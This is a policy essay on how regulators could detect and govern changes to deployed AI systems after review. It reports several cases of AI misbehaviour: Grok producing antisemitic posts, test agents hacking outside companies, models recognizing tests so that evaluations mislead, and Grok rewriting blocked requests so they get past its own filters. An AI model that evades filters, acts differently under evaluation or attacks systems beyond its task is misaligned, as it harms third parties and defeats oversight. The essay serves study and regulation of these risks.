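xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11pm Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that feeds instructions to the bot. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. When the post was extremist, Grok often joined in. It praised Hitler, produced antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

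The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code, reworked the system and promised to publish the new system prompt. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI describing the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That is xAI's own diagnosis, and the model's tendency to follow the update's instructions was surely part of the problem. But if xAI is right about what changed, a few lines of text had this effect without any further training. xAI had also reversed an unauthorized prompt change in May 2025, after Grok began making false claims about a "white genocide".

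### Deep Think, February 2026

When Google updated Deep Think on February 12, 2026, it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which lists results in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming but none on safety. For safety, Google at first relied on Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations. A week later, in its launch post *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google described that model as the "core intelligence" behind the Deep Think update. This confirms Gallagher's suspicion that the update already ran on a newer model. Longer reasoning therefore explains only a small part of the jump on ARC-AGI-2. The updated Deep Think scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 points higher without Deep Think.

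Google had handled an earlier Deep Think release differently. In August 2025 it published a separate safety document, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. The Decoder reported that "exceptional differences" from earlier models had triggered a full safety review.

The rule in force in February 2026 seems to have again required a risk assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called for a further assessment of any later version that was materially more capable. By Mowshowitz's account, Google maintained that the rule didn't apply, even after correcting its first statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card summarizes Google's safety tests, which focused on Deep Think and found that the model hadn't reached any of the capability levels Google considers critical.

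Google doesn't test every version in full because it relies on what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below an early-warning threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled tests will reach the critical level. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless tests, but Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the early-warning threshold for cybersecurity, so Google couldn't rely on the assumption in that area.

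Google has since changed the rule in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17. A later version now needs a full assessment only if its capabilities have materially increased *and* Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition resembles the EU Code's trigger for updating a Model Report. It also gives Google a better argument for skipping a full assessment of a future Deep Think.

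### Which rule would have caught them

Lawmakers have proposed or adopted three kinds of trigger for a new review. The first is the amount of training compute used for the change. The second is a significant increase in what the system can do, which Google's framework also uses. The third is a change in how the system responds to the same requests.

| Update | Training compute | Capability | Behavior |
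|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Almost certainly not, because it was a routine round of further training | No, because flattery isn't a new capability | Only with a test for flattery, which OpenAI didn't have |
| Grok, July 2025 | No, because the fault involved no training | No | Yes, if the test used the live system and included extremist posts |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | Unclear, because the model card gives no compute figure | Yes, on an ordinary reading of Google's rule | Probably not, because content-safety scores barely moved |

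A developer can apply a compute rule before testing anything, but such a rule would have missed at least two of these updates. A capability rule would have caught the third only if someone other than Google had decided what counted as material.

A behavior rule needs a way to compare versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple one:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

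Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* of the system does with it, such as answering it, refusing it or passing it to a human. *D* is the probability that the next version does something different. Suppose a developer replays 1,000 stored requests, and the new version refuses 12 that the old one answered and answers 8 that the old one refused. Then *D* is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Staff can read those 20 requests, starting with the 8 that only the new version answered.

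This wouldn't have helped with GPT-4o. Both versions answered the user who wanted praise for a bad idea, so both would count as "answer". *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately for that reason. Chance can also produce differences, as the repeated test of the further-trained models showed. A developer should first run the old version twice and see how often the results differ.

### What developers test and what people use

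A developer can test a model carefully and still learn little about the product, because the two differ. The simplest difference is in the version. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine AI providers, found that seven publish safety figures and six compare the safety of successive versions. But no provider publicly links these figures or comparisons to the version it is running. Google's cloud service, for example, offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version, so a customer can get a different model without changing any code.

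*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that test results for one version don't apply to the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats its tests. That is right if the results are meant to prove safety, but they can still be useful evidence. Gemini 3 Pro's content-safety results predicted its successor's very well, although its reasoning scores would have been a poor guide.

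Developers also test models with their safeguards off, because they need to find out how dangerous the models could be without them. In its first statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards during the hacking test. The test ran without the classifiers, the usual system prompt, the automatic review of the models' actions or the monitoring of their reasoning. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

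A safety case for ChatGPT could have been correct and still not have covered the system that attacked Hugging Face. The weights may be most dangerous inside the company before release, when staff remove the safeguards for testing. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had trouble with such tests. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked three companies, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet.

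Regulators need tests with safeguards off to estimate how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and tests of the finished product to see whether the safeguards work. A developer that loosens a classifier can often reuse the results from the first kind of test but has to repeat the tests of the finished product.

Even a test of the exact product can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models show signs of this roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use. When models mention being tested in those tests, it also seems to affect their decisions more often. Tests that imitated real use came much closer to matching it. A regulator that asked a developer to repeat its old tests after every change might therefore get results that are consistent but wrong.

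### Changes made by other people

All of this assumes that the developer controls the product. Some companies publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer's classifiers, monitoring and user restrictions run on its own servers, so they don't cover the downloaded copies, which it can't recall. Researchers have also shown that further training can weaken the safeguards built into a model, sometimes unintentionally.

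More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that restrictions on open weights would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses. Lau and colleagues report that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents. Nvidia cited this as evidence that defenders need open tools. Amodei doesn't want a categorical ban on open weights either, but he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

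Companies also modify models whose weights they can't download, by paying the developer for fine-tuning or by building their own software around the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls anyone who modifies another company's model a *downstream developer*, and the original company the *upstream developer*. A downstream developer can increase the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. It may do so by accident, for instance when improving the model's coding ability for honest programmers also helps hackers.

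Governments could regulate downstream developers directly by requiring them to test modified models for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. These developers are well placed to know what they changed. But there are many of them around the world, including individuals, and they often lack the information about the original model that proper testing requires. A uniform rule would also burden thousands of harmless projects.

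Alternatively, a law could require upstream developers to limit which modifications customers can make. The requirement would apply to a few rich companies instead of thousands of small ones. However, developers can't foresee every modification, and fear of liability may lead them to forbid useful ones. If their precautions fail, the regulator may have no power over the customer whose modification caused the problem.

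Governments could also leave the rules alone, publish voluntary guidance and clarify who has to pay for harm. Williams and colleagues favor guidance now, duties on the original developer that explicitly cover later modification, and targeted rules for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This combination seems right for models that customers reach through the developer's servers, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. For open-weight models, nearly all of the original developer's duties have to apply before release. The developer should test the model without safeguards and with good tools, as an attacker would use it, because some users will run it that way.

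Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a downstream developer that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If training the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25, which is twice the amount at which a model is presumed to belong in the AI Act's most heavily regulated class.

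Hardly anyone who adapts a model will use a third of the compute that trained it. The Commission's threshold therefore spares small companies a lot of paperwork, which was part of its purpose, but it is a poor measure of risk. Someone could give a model new tools, rewrite its instructions or remove its refusals and stay far below the threshold. The Commission calls the figure indicative and can revise it, and a test based on capabilities and safeguards would be a useful addition.

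### Which of Fable 5's changes were material

The evidence is strong enough to treat every new model version as a material change until tests show otherwise. This clearly includes Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the switch from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 as the fallback for blocked biology questions, which gave the affected users a new model. New tools and harnesses deserve the same treatment, at least when they let the model act on other computers.

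Edits to a system prompt are harder to sort by risk in advance, because most are trivial but a few are disastrous. Grok's developers don't seem to have known that they were changing its instructions at all. An approval process would not have stopped an edit that nobody knew to submit, but an automatic test of the live system before each release might have caught it in minutes. This evidence supports testing every change much more strongly than requiring an official to approve each one.

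Anthropic could supply the missing evidence on the loosened classifiers by running the same attacks, plus some new ones, against the old and new versions. For the exemption from 30-day data retention, the useful figure would be the number of slow attacks the stored traffic had exposed since June. If it had exposed none, exempting some customers may have added little risk. If it had exposed dozens, the exemption could have mattered more than either classifier update, even though it would not have changed the model's answers.

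## Checking that the system in use is the one presented

Outsiders know about the changes to Fable 5 because Anthropic announced them. A less open company could have made the same changes quietly, and only honest companies would follow a duty that nobody can check. Good test results don't solve this problem, as regulators learned from Volkswagen.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Before selling a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that it emits little enough nitrogen oxide, which harms the lungs. For years the official test took place in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesels with software that detected the test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the emissions controls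 fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit could be met on the road.

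Volkswagen told regulators that the high emissions had a technical cause and recalled the cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to certify the 2016 diesels until Volkswagen explained why. In August 2015, according to facts Volkswagen later admitted in court, an employee disobeyed supervisors and told California officials about the software that cheated emissions tests. The company formally confessed in September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

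The laboratory results were accurate, but the cars ran differently when customers drove them. Road measurements showed the discrepancy but not its cause, which took more than another year, a threat to Volkswagen's sales and help from an insider to establish. The EPA responded by adding tests that manufacturers couldn't predict, and the EU began requiring road tests in 2017.

An AI developer could cheat more easily than Volkswagen, because it runs the product on its own servers and can see who is asking. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could recognize well-known test questions, answer them with the advertised model, and answer everything else with a cheaper one. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done this to a regulator. But a regulator that always uses the same questions, from an account in its own name,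 would have trouble ruling it out.

### What an ordinary user can find out

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave their family name and developer but rarely gave their size correctly. With a system prompt that identified them as Meta's Llama, they usually answered that they were Llama.

Visible safeguards are easier to check. Anthropic notifies users when Fable 5 blocks a request and sends it to another model. Anyone with an account could submit the same 200 biology questions every Monday and count the notices. A sudden drop would suggest that Anthropic had loosened the classifier, though it wouldn't reveal how many dangerous requests now get through.

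The count would have missed the safeguard against competing models that Anthropic launched in June and soon regretted, because that safeguard made answers worse without any notice. Users also cannot see monitoring or data retention.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a service's answers with those of a known model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) concerns companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models and might, for instance, have compressed them to save money. Meta publishes the weights, so a customer can run the original model and check whether the paid service behaves the same way.

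The tester sends both versions the same 25 prompts, each an unfinished snippet of Wikipedia text, and collects about 10 continuations per prompt from each. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the tester can't just look for differences. Instead, the test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they contain the same *token*, a word or piece of a word. The distance between the two versions is then

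distance = *S*(original, original) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(original, service)

where *S* is the average number of matching positions. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the two versions look the same. If they match at only 9, the distance is 6. The tester then works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

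Gao and colleagues' test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4% when the false-alarm rate was set at 5%. Using only Wikipedia prompts, it could also detect whether a model had received extra training on computer code, because such training slightly changes how a model writes about everything. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial Llama services, at a cost of less than a dollar per check, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's weights.

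This method can't directly verify Claude or GPT models, because outsiders don't have the weights. They can use last month's answers as the reference, but the test then shows only whether the service has changed since last month. It can't detect a change the developer made after the regulator's test but before those answers were collected.

Later methods made that kind of monitoring much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent services the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its reply. This could reveal a single step of further training and cost about 14 cents a year per service. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. Of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks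 didn't reply.

Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned these probabilities. Anthropic's didn't when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for them by searching for inputs on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model then shifts which token it usually produces, so the tester needs only the text of the answers. They tried the method on 131 services. Outside monitoring of this kind could also help developers. The paper recalls that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the problem, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

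However, a tester can't tell from an alarm alone what changed. Either a new model or a new graphics chip can trigger one, so a regulator that investigated every alarm would waste a lot of time.

Some newer tests avoid such false alarms by ignoring changes that providers may legitimately make. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch a provider that secretly answers only some requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, it usually detected the substitution when 10% of answers came from the cheaper model, but it missed one substitute, the previous version of the same model. Both *API-TAIL* and *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, count a provider's default system prompt as legitimate variation. That suits a customer who wants the right model, but a regulator may care most about the prompt, since Grok's caused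 most of the harm in July 2025.

### Safeguards that rarely act

All these tests use either a few hundred ordinary requests at most or the same short input repeatedly. A classifier doesn't affect ordinary requests, so a developer could switch it off without changing any answers in these tests.

A random check is unlikely to catch a safeguard that is rarely triggered. Anthropic's invisible safeguard of June affected 0.03% of traffic, by the company's estimate. Even if a tester's 250 requests had been typical of that traffic, the chance that at least one triggered the safeguard was about 7% (1 − 0.9997^250). The tester would also have had to notice that the answer was worse than usual.

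Testing a classifier requires sending it requests it should block. An outsider who sends hundreds of hacking requests may lose their account, and some requests may be illegal to make. Anthropic's public bounty gives some testers permission, but the company sets the terms. A regulator needs its own permission to attack the live product, using accounts the developer can't identify and attacks it hasn't seen.

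### What inspectors could check from inside

With the developer's cooperation, or a legal power like the AI Office's to demand access, officials can check much more.

A **change log** records who changed what, and when. It makes it riskier for a company to lie later about what it recorded, but it can't prove that the company recorded everything. Even a complete log might not reveal a harmful change, since the prompt change that caused Grok's July incident would probably have appeared as a routine code update. Developers keep such records for their own engineers, but none appears to give a regulator a complete log of changes to its safeguards.

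**Cryptographic fingerprints.** A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing even one comma in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. On June 30, Anthropic could have given Commerce the fingerprints of Fable 5's weights, system prompt, classifier and blocking threshold. An inspector could then have returned in September and recalculated them without taking away any secrets. A match would prove that the files were identical, but not that customers were using them rather than different files on another server. A mismatch would show only that something had changed, because fixing a typo alters the fingerprint as completely as deleting a safety rule. Sites that distribute open weights routinely publish fingerprints, but there is no public sign that any frontier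 developer has registered them with a regulator.

**Hardware attestation** can close that last gap. A special chip calculates the software's fingerprint as it loads and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer's device can check the signature and send data only if the fingerprint is on an approved list. Apple does this for the cloud servers behind its AI features. Cai and colleagues consider such hardware a promising way to prove which model is running, though it depends on providers adopting it.

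Attestation still does not show whether the approved software is safe, and it does not cover requests sent to a machine without it. Whoever owns the machine can also attack the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed they could extract the signing keys from current systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the chip, but Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that one such method took several minutes per proof for a fairly small model. No frontier developer is publicly known to use attestation to show a regulator which classifier its customers get.

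**Samples of classifier decisions.** An inspector could read a random sample of real requests and see what the classifier did with each. This would show how the classifier works in actual use, but dangerous requests are so rare that the sample could easily fail to show that it had got worse. In the earlier example, a million requests included 100 attacks, of which the old classifier missed 5 and the new one missed 60. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain an expected 0.05 missed attacks with the old classifier and 0.6 with the new one, so the inspector would probably find none in either case. If the inspector instead read the 10,000 requests that came closest to being blocked, and these included all the missed attacks, the inspector would find 5 with the old classifier and 60 with the new one.

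An inspector who samples customers' requests would need to follow strict confidentiality rules because the requests are private. The inspector could not sample requests from customers whose data the developer does not retain. No developer is publicly known to provide samples of requests to a regulator.

There has been more progress on government tests of the live product. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. CAISI then examined the replacement classifier in June. These tests can show that particular attacks fail on the day they are tried, but not that the same classifier is still running months later.

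Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes further cooperation that also includes testing *before* deployment. The government may be planning more than that, since Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that CAISI and the National Security Agency would play a crucial role in "setting and monitoring" standards for models. Neither agency has publicly described a program of unannounced tests on models already on sale.

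Evaluators who work inside a company can ask why a threshold changed and can hear about changes that no external test would reveal. Several bills would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI has already let in a team from Apollo Research. Such evaluators can confirm what they see, but a company employs thousands of people and makes many changes a day, so a small team depends heavily on staff to point out the important ones.

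### When the model recognizes the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but a language model may recognize one unaided, from a scenario that is too neat or a company name that sounds invented. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while humans scored 0.92. The study of simulated deployment found that models show signs of recognizing a test far more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use.

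If a model recognizes that it is being tested, a good result is weaker evidence, even though recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves better because it thinks someone is watching. This is especially true for claims about the model's own conduct, such as whether it will lie or break out of a test environment. Recognition matters less for claims about a separate classifier, which scores each request and has no plans of its own. Regulators can therefore trust a live test of a classifier more than a test of a model's honesty, provided the developer doesn't recognize the regulator's test account.

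The best remedy is to measure performance in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. For AI, this could mean replaying real requests with the personal details removed, or reviewing what agents did in customers' systems.

### California's auditor laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to build up a profession of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

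The first law (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) sets rules for anyone who conducts a *covered AI audit*, an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell these audits. Auditors may not check their own work, or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. Their report must describe any deficiencies, whether the client followed its own safety standards (within the scope of the audit), and what the auditor couldn't examine for lack of access. The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

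The second law, SB 813, creates *independent verification organizations*, auditors that the state recognizes as having special expertise in assessing AI risks. Fathom, which favors a market of private verifiers, sponsored the bill. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for choosing these organizations. Developers may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the audit's result. If someone later sues over harm from the system, a court can consider the audit but doesn't have to accept it as decisive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

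Auditors may examine changes after release, but neither SB 53 nor SB 813 requires them to. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their frameworks at all times, so a compliance audit could check whether a promised classifier was still running six months after launch. SB 813 also refers to systems "in operation". A June version of the bill was more explicit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), it would have required verifiers to be able to decide whether a system needed ongoing monitoring, periodic reassessment or another review after deployment. The legislature dropped that wording before the final vote.

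Such an audit would be most useful if the developer had promised something specific in its framework, such as a classifier that stops 99% of a certain set of attacks, because the auditor could then run those attacks.

Anthropic's June proposal, quoted in the committee's analysis, would go further in some ways. Developers would have to engage independent evaluators regularly, show them the unredacted risk report and their most capable models, and let them publish whether they disagreed with the report's main claims. But an evaluator who reads a report every few months could miss a safeguard that the company weakened and then restored between reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add in their Carnegie study that California still needs to strengthen its supply of capable evaluators.

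### Employees who speak up

Sometimes only an employee knows that a change happened, or that the company's stated reason for it was false. According to the Governor of California (2025), SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who adjusts a filter to please customers may not qualify, and neither may an outside contractor who labels training data. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

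Whistleblowers are also a poor substitute for routine checks, because people speak up only when they think something is wrong. If a team believes its looser classifier is just as safe, nobody on it will report the change to the Attorney General. Even when people do speak up internally, the problem may continue. Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the software as early as 2006, but it stayed in use for years.

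### Which duties officials can check now

Precise public promises are the easiest to check. For instance, a testing organization can run xAI's lying test on a new Grok model. This is a reason to hold developers to their public promises, but only to the specific ones.

Change plans are also workable with existing means if they include a test. CAISI has shown it can examine a classifier within weeks, and it could run secret attacks through ordinary accounts before and after each planned update. It would still need a reliable log to learn about changes outside the plan.

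Officials who approve a single configuration need to notice any significant departure from it. Outsiders will usually notice a new model, but probably not a threshold that moved from 0.3 to 0.5. Digital fingerprints and surprise inspections could reveal that change using technology that is decades old. But no law requires these checks for frontier models, and there are no inspectors to carry them out.

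A safety argument is harder to check, because it may depend on monitoring, staff decisions and what attackers can get elsewhere. An official would need regular access to the company's records and people. So far, only a few private evaluators have access, and theirs is temporary.

Letting developers change safeguards freely requires the least checking in advance. But if they must instead pay for the harm that results, a victim has to show which classifier was running on the day of an attack, perhaps a year earlier. Unless developers have a duty to record this, the evidence may no longer exist.

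Some changes would not show up in any external test. When Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without data retention, the answers they received stayed the same. If the company had not disclosed the change, officials could have learned of it only from its records, its customers or someone who worked there.

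## What courts do when a company departs from what it told a regulator

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over such records. But in the United States nobody can sue merely because a product has changed since a regulator examined it. A law has to give them the right to sue, and which law applies depends on whom the company misled or hurt: a regulator, a consumer, an injured user, a government customer or an investor.

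A hypothetical case helps compare these routes. In June, a developer tells CAISI, and writes in its system card, that a classifier screens every request and blocks 98% of those asking for help with hacking. In September, the developer switches off the classifier for business customers, who had complained about it. It doesn't announce the change and leaves the June card on its website.

### Lying to the regulator

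It is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to an agency about something that matters to its work, or to conspire to obstruct that work by deceit. Only the Justice Department can bring these charges, and it has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone at the company meant to deceive.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, the software behind the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing admitted that in November 2016 two of its technical pilots realized both that MCAS now worked at low speeds and that the FAA officials who decided on pilot training still thought it didn't. The pilots didn't tell the officials, who finished their report without mentioning MCAS. Boeing was charged because its pilots let the officials keep relying on a description that had once been true.

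Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and by promising to improve its compliance with fraud laws. If it kept its promises for three years, prosecutors would drop the charge. Two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, and the department presented a new deal in 2025 that required no plea. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the new deal's terms: a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families, and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programs.

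O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors had defended the deal by citing the risk that a jury would acquit Boeing (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). The risk was real, since a jury had acquitted in 2022 the only individual charged, Boeing's former chief technical pilot.

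The families of the dead could not take over the prosecution. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the appeals court called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. Cassell is not a neutral source, but the case shows how much the outcome depends on the government's willingness to go to trial. Boeing paid or committed more than $3.6 billion under the two deals, and no court convicted it.

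In the invented case, the June statement to CAISI was true when the developer made it. To prosecute the company for its silence since September, the department would generally have to show that the company had a legal duty to report the change, and no federal law clearly imposes one for classifiers. But if CAISI asked in October whether the classifier still screened every request, and an employee who knew it did not said yes, that answer could be a crime. An agency that wants to make silence risky can therefore ask every developer each quarter whether any of its earlier statements are no longer true.

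### Breaking a promise to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it has to show that a claim would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Private citizens can't sue under the federal law, but every state has a similar one, and many let consumers sue.

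In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of overstating how well the scanners detected weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

The FTC's privacy cases deal more directly with later changes. Gateway Learning, the company behind the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it rewrote its policy to allow this, and applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. The FTC called this unfair, and Gateway settled in 2004. A company can change its promises to future customers, but it can't use a new policy to take back promises it made to get data it already holds.

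A developer that promised not to train on customers' conversations, then changed its policy to train on those it had already collected, would be in Gateway's position. Loosening a classifier is different because it makes no new use of anything customers have already provided.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, which forbade it to misrepresent its privacy controls. The FTC later alleged that Facebook's settings had misled users about how much data their friends' apps could collect, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. A similar order against an AI developer could forbid it to misrepresent which safeguards are running, and a false statement about them in a system card would then expose the developer to fines.

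In the invented case, anyone who read the card in October would wrongly believe that the classifier screened every request. The FTC would still have to show that this mattered to customers, and it may not have mattered to them. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares about its self-harm filter, but someone buying a programming assistant has little reason to care whether it refuses to help other people hack hospitals. Consumer law therefore works best for safeguards that protect the user, and rather badly for those that protect everyone else from the user, which include nearly all the safeguards at issue with Fable 5.

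### The states against xAI and OpenAI

That may be why the states' cases against AI developers mostly concern sexual images, children and suicide.

In January 2026, Grok users posted large numbers of sexualized images of real people on X. xAI announced restrictions mid-month, but in early February Reuters found that Grok still made such images, even when users warned that the subjects hadn't consented, according to IBTimes Australia's *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok Spicy Mode Deepfakes* (2026). California had opened an investigation in January. Thirty-five other attorneys general wrote to xAI that "you must do more than disable their use", according to Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern* (2026). Most of them had not announced a formal investigation.

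California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, likewise told Reuters that a company isn't forgiven for what it did just because it has stopped, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Tightening a safeguard can limit a developer's future liability, but it doesn't remove liability for what the developer has already done.

On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok, each under its own consumer protection law. The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns the former xAI. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) explains that Virginia accuses the companies of leaving out safeguards that most competitors used and of misrepresenting the safeguards they had. Virginia alleges that X's statements in January about stopping Grok from undressing people in photos were false or misleading, partly because users could still make such images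 in the separate Grok app and on its website. If so, X described a safeguard that covered one configuration of Grok and let people think it covered all of them.

FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports that state investigators also tested Grok shortly before the filing. They found that when Grok's filters blocked a request, Grok identified the words that had triggered them and wrote a version that got through. Virginia contrasted this with the companies' written promises of "zero tolerance" and quoted the system prompt xAI had published, which told Grok to "assume good intent". Publishing the prompt made the state's job easier, and another company's lawyers may wrongly conclude that the company should keep its own prompts private.

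SpaceX's AI subsidiary says that it forbids such images and promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways around them (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It also says that it keeps testing and adjusting its safeguards as users change tactics (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes*). That would be a fair answer if the weaknesses were accidental, but a poor one if Virginia can prove its claim that the company loosened the restrictions to attract users.

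Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each willful violation, so penalties for 400 violations could total $1 million, the maximum for a single violation under SB 53. Before suing, the state asked the companies to sign an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to follow the law, and they declined. The court in Richmond had not set a first hearing date when the state filed. A proposed class action by people shown in such images is also proceeding in federal court in California, where the judge refused in September to move the case to Texas or pause it.

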